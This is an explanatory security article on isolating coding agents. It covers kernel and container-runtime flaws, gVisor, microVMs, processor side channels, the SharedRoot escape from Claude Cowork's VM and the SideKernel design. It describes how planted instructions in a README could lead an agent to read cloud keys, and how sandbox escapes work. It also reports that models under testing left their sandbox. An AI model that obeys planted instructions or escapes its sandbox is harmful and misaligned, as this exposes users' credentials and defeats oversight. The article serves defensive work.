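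## Flaws in the kernel and the runtime, and what a separate kernel changes

Ana's precautions so far depend on the kernel, which enforces the rules, and on the program that builds the sandbox. Both have had flaws that let sandboxed code reach the host's files. Running the agent's commands on a separate kernel guards against many of these flaws, but it protects Ana's keys only if the host doesn't share them with that kernel.

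### Why one kernel flaw can defeat every rule

Linux keeps a record of each process in kernel memory, including its user ID, capabilities, namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock limits. When a sandboxed command tries to open `~/.aws/credentials`, the kernel uses this record to decide what happens. A flaw that lets a program write to kernel memory may let it edit its own record, for example to give itself root's user ID and the host's file tree. The command then passes the kernel's usual checks. Adding layers of rules doesn't help much, because the same kernel enforces them all.

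Other flaws give an attacker root's powers less directly. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in a page cache, which is memory that the whole machine shares. If a flaw lets a program change the cached copy of a file it may only read, an attacker can alter a system program that runs as root and have their own instructions run as root too. Mounting `/usr` read-only in the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the sandbox and the host use the same cached copy.

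Containers on one machine also share the kernel's network code and memory management. A flaw in how the kernel parses a network packet therefore affects every container on the host (shayon.dev). The kernel has tens of millions of lines of C in which such a flaw might occur. Podala Narasimha concludes that agents that execute generated code need stronger isolation than a standard container provides.

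The case for a separate kernel is weaker on a developer's own laptop. The sandbox author at shayon.dev thinks the main danger there is a helpful agent that is sometimes careless or confused, and that ordinary operating-system rules are meant for that danger rather than for kernel exploits. That fairly describes most sessions, but whoever wrote the hidden comment in Ana's README could also include a ready-made exploit for the agent to run. Models can also get out without an outside attacker. According to The Hacker News, models that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox in July 2026.

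### Flaws in the program that builds a container

A container runtime creates a container's namespaces and mounts, then starts the command inside. It needs broad access to the host to do this, and it works with material that an attacker may control, such as the files in an image. If Ana builds a container from her project's instructions, a contributor can influence what the image contains.

Docker normally uses a runtime called runc. In version 1.1.11 and earlier, runc leaked an internal file descriptor while starting a process in a container. Launchpad's *CVE 2024-21626* explains that the process could end up with a working directory in the host's file tree. A malicious image could cause this too, and variants of the attack could overwrite programs on the host. OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10. Version 1.1.12 fixed it.

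The container's mount namespace worked correctly throughout. The kernel stops `..` at the container's root only for lookups that start below that root. If a process's working directory is on the host, outside that root, a relative path can lead up through the host's directories and down to `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`. The file's permission bits wouldn't protect it either, because Docker's default settings let root in a container ignore them.

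In November 2025, runc's developers disclosed three more flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) describes one involving masked paths, such as `/proc/kcore`, which Docker hides from containers. To mask a file, runc mounted the container's own `/dev/null`, which is normally empty, over it. But runc didn't check carefully enough that what it mounted really was `/dev/null`.

An attacker who substituted something else could make runc mount that instead. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-31133*, this could leave a mask missing, disclose information from the host or allow a full escape from the container. runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fixed the flaw. The mistake resembles the path races in agent programs.

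OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025) describes a similar weakness in the mount that gives a container its console. The remaining flaw let an attacker redirect runc's own writes to `/proc`. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) calls it a more sophisticated version of a 2019 flaw involving the security settings that runc applies to a container's process. If a runtime writes such a setting to the wrong place, even a correct SELinux or AppArmor policy may not apply to the container.

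Ana should update both the kernel and the runtime, since updating one doesn't fix flaws in the other. Running containers in a user namespace can also limit what an escaped process can do on the host.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor puts another kernel between the agent's commands and Linux. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. According to shayon.dev, it reimplements around 200 Linux system calls, enough for most applications.

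By default, gVisor uses a seccomp trap to catch each system call before Linux carries it out. gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry, then handles the call. When the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes its own system calls from a restricted set of about 70. A separate process called the Gofer opens files for it.

Suppose Ana runs the agent's shell under gVisor and shares only `~/code/app`. If the hidden comment leads the agent to run `cat /home/ana/.aws/credentials`, the following would happen.

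1. `cat` calls `openat`, and the trap passes the call to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in the container's file tree.
3. The Gofer can supply the container's own files and the shared project, but neither includes `.aws`.
4. The Sentry returns "No such file or directory" to `cat`.

When a supervisor checks a path and then lets Linux continue the call, another thread can change the path after the check. The Sentry avoids this problem because it carries out the call itself, using the path it has already read.

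If a hostile test contains an exploit for Linux's file-handling code, the exploit usually reaches the code in gVisor's Sentry instead, where the same flaw doesn't exist. The attacker has to find a flaw in the Sentry, take over that process, and then escape to the host through the limited system calls the Sentry may make. gVisor has had flaws of its own, so it makes an escape harder but doesn't rule one out.

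One gVisor container doesn't automatically keep several jobs apart. If a company runs two customers' agents in the same container, they share a Sentry and may share files. The company needs to give each job its own file tree and user inside the container or, preferably, a new container. Podala Narasimha advises against keeping a sandbox between users, because planted instructions or leftover data can pass from one session to the next.

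### MicroVMs such as Firecracker and Kata

A virtual machine gives the agent a complete Linux kernel of its own, called the guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, under the control of a hypervisor, which on Linux is a part of the host kernel called KVM. An ordinary host program, the virtual machine monitor, sets up the machine and imitates its disk and network card.

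A microVM leaves out most of the hardware that a traditional virtual machine emulates. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, notes that Amazon uses Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor for microVMs, for its cloud services Lambda and Fargate. To keep the attack surface small, Firecracker leaves out features such as direct access to graphics processors. Kata Containers applies the same approach to Kubernetes by running each pod in a lightweight virtual machine.

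When a command in a microVM calls `openat`, the guest kernel handles the call and the host kernel never receives it. The host receives simpler requests, such as to read a numbered block of a virtual disk or send a network packet. The monitor makes host system calls to carry out these requests, so the host kernel still has an attack surface. An attacker who controls the guest kernel has to find a flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or the processor's virtualization features to escape. The sandbox author at shayon.dev calls such flaws "rare and highly prized".

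The host can give the guest files by supplying a disk image or by sharing one of its own directories. With a disk image, the guest can read only what the image contains. With a shared directory, a host process opens files there at the guest's request. That process has the host's access, so whoever configures the share decides how much of that access the guest can use.

In the table, a hostile program in each sandbox tries to read Ana's keys. The host shares only `~/code/app` in every row but the last.

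| Attempt | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the keys by their path | No such file | No such file | No such file |
| Open an existing hard link to the keys in the workspace | It prints the keys. | It prints the keys. | It prints the keys. |
| Exploit a flaw in Linux's handling of a system call | The program may take over the host and read the keys. | The call reaches the Sentry, so the exploit normally fails. | The program may take over the guest, which doesn't contain the keys. |
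| Open the keys when Ana has shared her whole home directory | It prints the keys. | It prints the keys. | It prints the keys. |

A separate kernel therefore makes the biggest difference in the third row. It does nothing for a file that the host deliberately supplies.

Mac users often have some of this separation already. Docker on a Mac runs Linux containers inside one shared virtual machine, so a flaw in that machine's Linux kernel exposes the other containers before macOS. Apple's newer Containerization framework gives each container its own virtual machine and kernel. In either case, whether Ana's keys are exposed still depends on which Mac directories she shares.

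### What a separate kernel costs

Firecracker and gVisor both start in a fraction of a second, according to Wang and Zheng's figures, so Ana would hardly notice the delay if she kept one sandbox open for the whole session. The delay matters more to a service that creates thousands of short-lived sandboxes. Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel.

Services can avoid much of the startup delay by taking a snapshot, which saves a running virtual machine's memory and disks. They install a project's dependencies once, take the snapshot and start copies of the machine from it within milliseconds. Every copy contains whatever was in memory at the time of the snapshot, so the service should take it before any user's secret enters the machine. Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox project reduces the delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes ready.

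File-heavy work slows down more under gVisor. Each system call passes through the Sentry, and opening a file may also involve the Gofer. The delay is rarely noticeable in a short script, but a large test suite may open tens of thousands of small files. If each one took an extra tenth of a millisecond, 50,000 of them would add five seconds. Ana can measure the slowdown for her own project by timing its tests inside and outside gVisor.

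In a microVM, the overhead depends more on where the files are. The guest kernel can cache files from its own disk, and most operations on them never leave the guest. Operations on files in a directory shared from the host may have to go through a host process. It therefore makes sense to install packages on the guest's disk and share only the source code, which also exposes fewer host files.

Users complain about inconvenience at least as often as slowness. Prasakis surveyed 33 people who used a sandbox for coding agents or had stopped using one. Eight said they had to set everything up from scratch, and eight had trouble with networking. Seven found sharing files hard or slow, and four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that saving 100 milliseconds at startup wouldn't persuade many people to use a sandbox.

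Isolation has another drawback for companies. The security software on an employee's laptop normally watches for suspicious programs, but the isolation that contains the agent also stops this software from inspecting processes inside the virtual machine. Companies considering Cowork complained to Anthropic about this. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

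### What a shared processor can leak

Code in a gVisor container or a microVM still runs on the host's processor. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and start executing them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work can leave traces in its caches. Another program can sometimes detect those traces by measuring how long memory accesses take, and use this hardware side channel to work out data that it has no permission to read.

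The Meltdown flaw, disclosed in 2018, let ordinary programs read kernel memory on many Intel processors. A variant of Foreshadow, disclosed later that year, could let a guest read data belonging to the hypervisor or another virtual machine. These attacks could succeed even if the file rules were correct, and neither gVisor nor a guest kernel is a complete defense against them.

Processor and kernel updates block the known attacks or make them much harder, though they often slow the machine somewhat. Cloud companies can also keep two customers from sharing a processor core at the same time. To steal Ana's keys this way, an attacker would need them to be in memory while the hostile code was running, perhaps because another of her tools had just used them. On a laptop, that is usually more work than persuading her to approve a command. The risk deserves more attention on a server that runs strangers'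 code beside other customers' secrets.

### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

In May 2026, Anthropic described Claude Cowork's virtual machine as having its own Linux kernel, file tree and list of processes. Cowork mounted the folder the user chose and the `.claude` folder, and "nothing else on the host is visible". Anthropic listed six main isolation mechanisms, two of which worked outside the guest kernel and so would still hold if an agent became root inside the machine. The guest enforced the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because it relied on the outer layers.

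Users had good reason to leave these details to Anthropic. When Cowork was new, the developer Simon Willison described it as regular Claude Code with a simpler interface and a "filesystem sandbox configured for you".

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that on July 23, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed an escape called SharedRoot. They connected a folder to a fresh Cowork session on a Mac and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder without a permission prompt. It could reach whatever the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

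#### From a guest flaw to files on the Mac

According to Accomplish's account in The Hacker News, Cowork mounted the Mac's entire file tree in the virtual machine with write access. Only root in the guest could see this mount. The agent's commands ran as an unprivileged user behind a seccomp filter, so they normally couldn't use it.

So the guest kernel was protecting most of the Mac's files from the agent. If Ana had connected only `~/Documents/Claude`, an ordinary command could not have read `/Users/ana/.aws/credentials`, but a command running as guest root could have read the keys through the mount.

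A flaw in the guest kernel, CVE-2026-46331, made this possible. It was in Linux code that edits network packets. Before changing data that other parts of the system might share, the code was supposed to make a private copy. Debian's *CVE-2026-46331* explains that the kernel calculated how much to copy before it knew exactly where each change would go. Some changes could therefore land outside the private copy and corrupt the page cache. The fix makes the calculation separately for each change.

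An ordinary user can't normally configure this packet-editing code, but Cowork's guest let the agent's user create user and network namespaces, where it gained the necessary capability. The researchers used the flaw to become root in the guest. The Mac was already sharing its files with the guest, so they didn't need a flaw in Apple's hypervisor to reach them.

SOCRadar also stresses that the kernel flaw alone couldn't have affected the Mac. The attack relied on the permitted namespaces, a privileged background program in the guest and the unusually broad mount. Removing any one of these could have interrupted it, but only a narrower mount would also have limited the damage from a different guest flaw.

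| Change | Effect on SharedRoot | Effect if the guest kernel has another flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Install the kernel fix | It removes the flaw that the researchers used. | None |
| Block user namespaces for the agent's commands | They can't reach the flawed code this way. | It helps only if the new attack needs a user namespace. |
| Tighten the seccomp filter and stop Linux loading unused components automatically | Both can keep the agent away from the flawed code. | They help only if they block the code with the new flaw. |
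| Make the mount of the Mac's files read-only | The agent can't change the Mac's files but can still read the keys. | The keys remain readable. |
| Share only the folders the user connected | Guest root finds no other Mac files in the mount. | The keys stay outside the guest. |

Accomplish recommended all of these changes except the kernel update, which its principal security researcher, Oren Yomtov, considered insufficient. He argued that similar flaws appear regularly in the same part of Linux, and that any given machine probably always has one unpatched. Even when a fix for Linux exists, the product's virtual machine may not include it yet. OSV's *CVE-2026-46331* (2026) dates the public record of this flaw to June 16, more than five weeks before Accomplish disclosed SharedRoot.

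#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a direct fix. A later version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default, which avoided the local attack. The Hacker News reported that people who still ran it locally remained exposed. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been affected.

The researchers have the stronger case that the broad mount is a defect in Cowork. Anthropic didn't write the kernel flaw, but its May description of the design said a compromised Claude should be able to reach only the workspace and any connectors the user had added. A virtual machine is supposed to contain an agent even if it takes over the guest. According to the researchers, this one confined the agent's code but let the guest's root user reach the Mac's files.

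After the earlier data theft through its own API, Anthropic said that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable, while the proxy it had built itself had failed. SharedRoot seems to fit that pattern, because the attack used a file-sharing arrangement that Anthropic had added around the hypervisor and didn't break the hypervisor itself.

#### Where Cowork runs now

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that sessions now run in temporary cloud sandboxes by default. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their device before October 6, 2026, can still run locally. Organizations with existing desktop deployments can also run sessions locally.

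A cloud session can request local files through the Claude Desktop app, but only from folders the user has connected and only while the app is online. An attacker who takes over the cloud sandbox's kernel doesn't get a mount of the whole laptop. But the app's permission checks are now an important part of the boundary, and any local files that Claude opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing. Someone who chose a local session to keep documents on the device may not like that tradeoff.

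For local access, Anthropic advises administrators to allow work folders such as `~/Documents/Claude` instead of the home folder, which contains SSH keys. Claude can read every allowed folder, whatever mode the administrator chooses.

### SideKernel's smaller share

Prasakis designed SideKernel in 2026 as a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on Macs. He assumes that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside the sandbox, so SideKernel's protection for the Mac's other files shouldn't depend on keeping the agent from becoming root in it.

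The virtual machine monitor uses Apple's Virtualization framework and a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers. SideKernel checks the kernel and the guest's system files against known fingerprints. A small program in the guest mounts the directory where Ana started SideKernel, with read and write access. Her Amazon keys aren't in the guest if she starts it in `~/code/app`, but if she starts it in her home directory, the guest can read them and the separate kernel doesn't protect them.

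Claude can request another file with a command called `sk-drop`, but Ana has to approve the request on the Mac. SideKernel gives Claude instructions for using the command, so a hijacked model could use it to request `~/.aws/credentials`. The protection then depends on Ana noticing what she is approving.

After the first login, SideKernel keeps Claude's login credentials outside the guest, and a proxy on the Mac adds them to requests. Ana can cut off the guest's internet access, except to Anthropic's API, and Claude needs her approval to turn it back on. Anyone adapting this design should make the proxy reject other people's keys, because the earlier theft from Cowork used Anthropic's API, which this design still allows.

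Some conveniences weaken the separation between the guest and the Mac. SideKernel automatically makes the guest's network services available on the Mac, so a hostile agent could offer a malicious service there. Prasakis accepts this risk because users had complained about configuring ports themselves. The forwarded service can't read the Mac's files directly, but it may be able to attack a program that connects to it.

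Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests of whether a product had a built-in way to do something users wanted.

| Tests | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing files | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Networking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Setting up the environment | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 19 of 23 | 19 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

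The scores are useful for comparing features, but they don't measure speed or resistance to an attack. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, and he acknowledges the possible bias. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review. Given SharedRoot, a reviewer could sensibly start by checking that guest root can't use the share to reach anything on the Mac outside the chosen directory.

A Linux guest also can't run every Mac project. Someone developing a native macOS app may still need Seatbelt or a separate Mac for the tests. Whether a microVM is safer than Seatbelt depends on the threat and on how well each developer has implemented the sandbox, and Prasakis doesn't claim that a microVM is always safer.

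Adoption may matter more for now. In his survey, 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents (38 percent) currently ran them in a sandbox. He thinks the real share is probably lower, because his respondents were unusually interested in security. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it.
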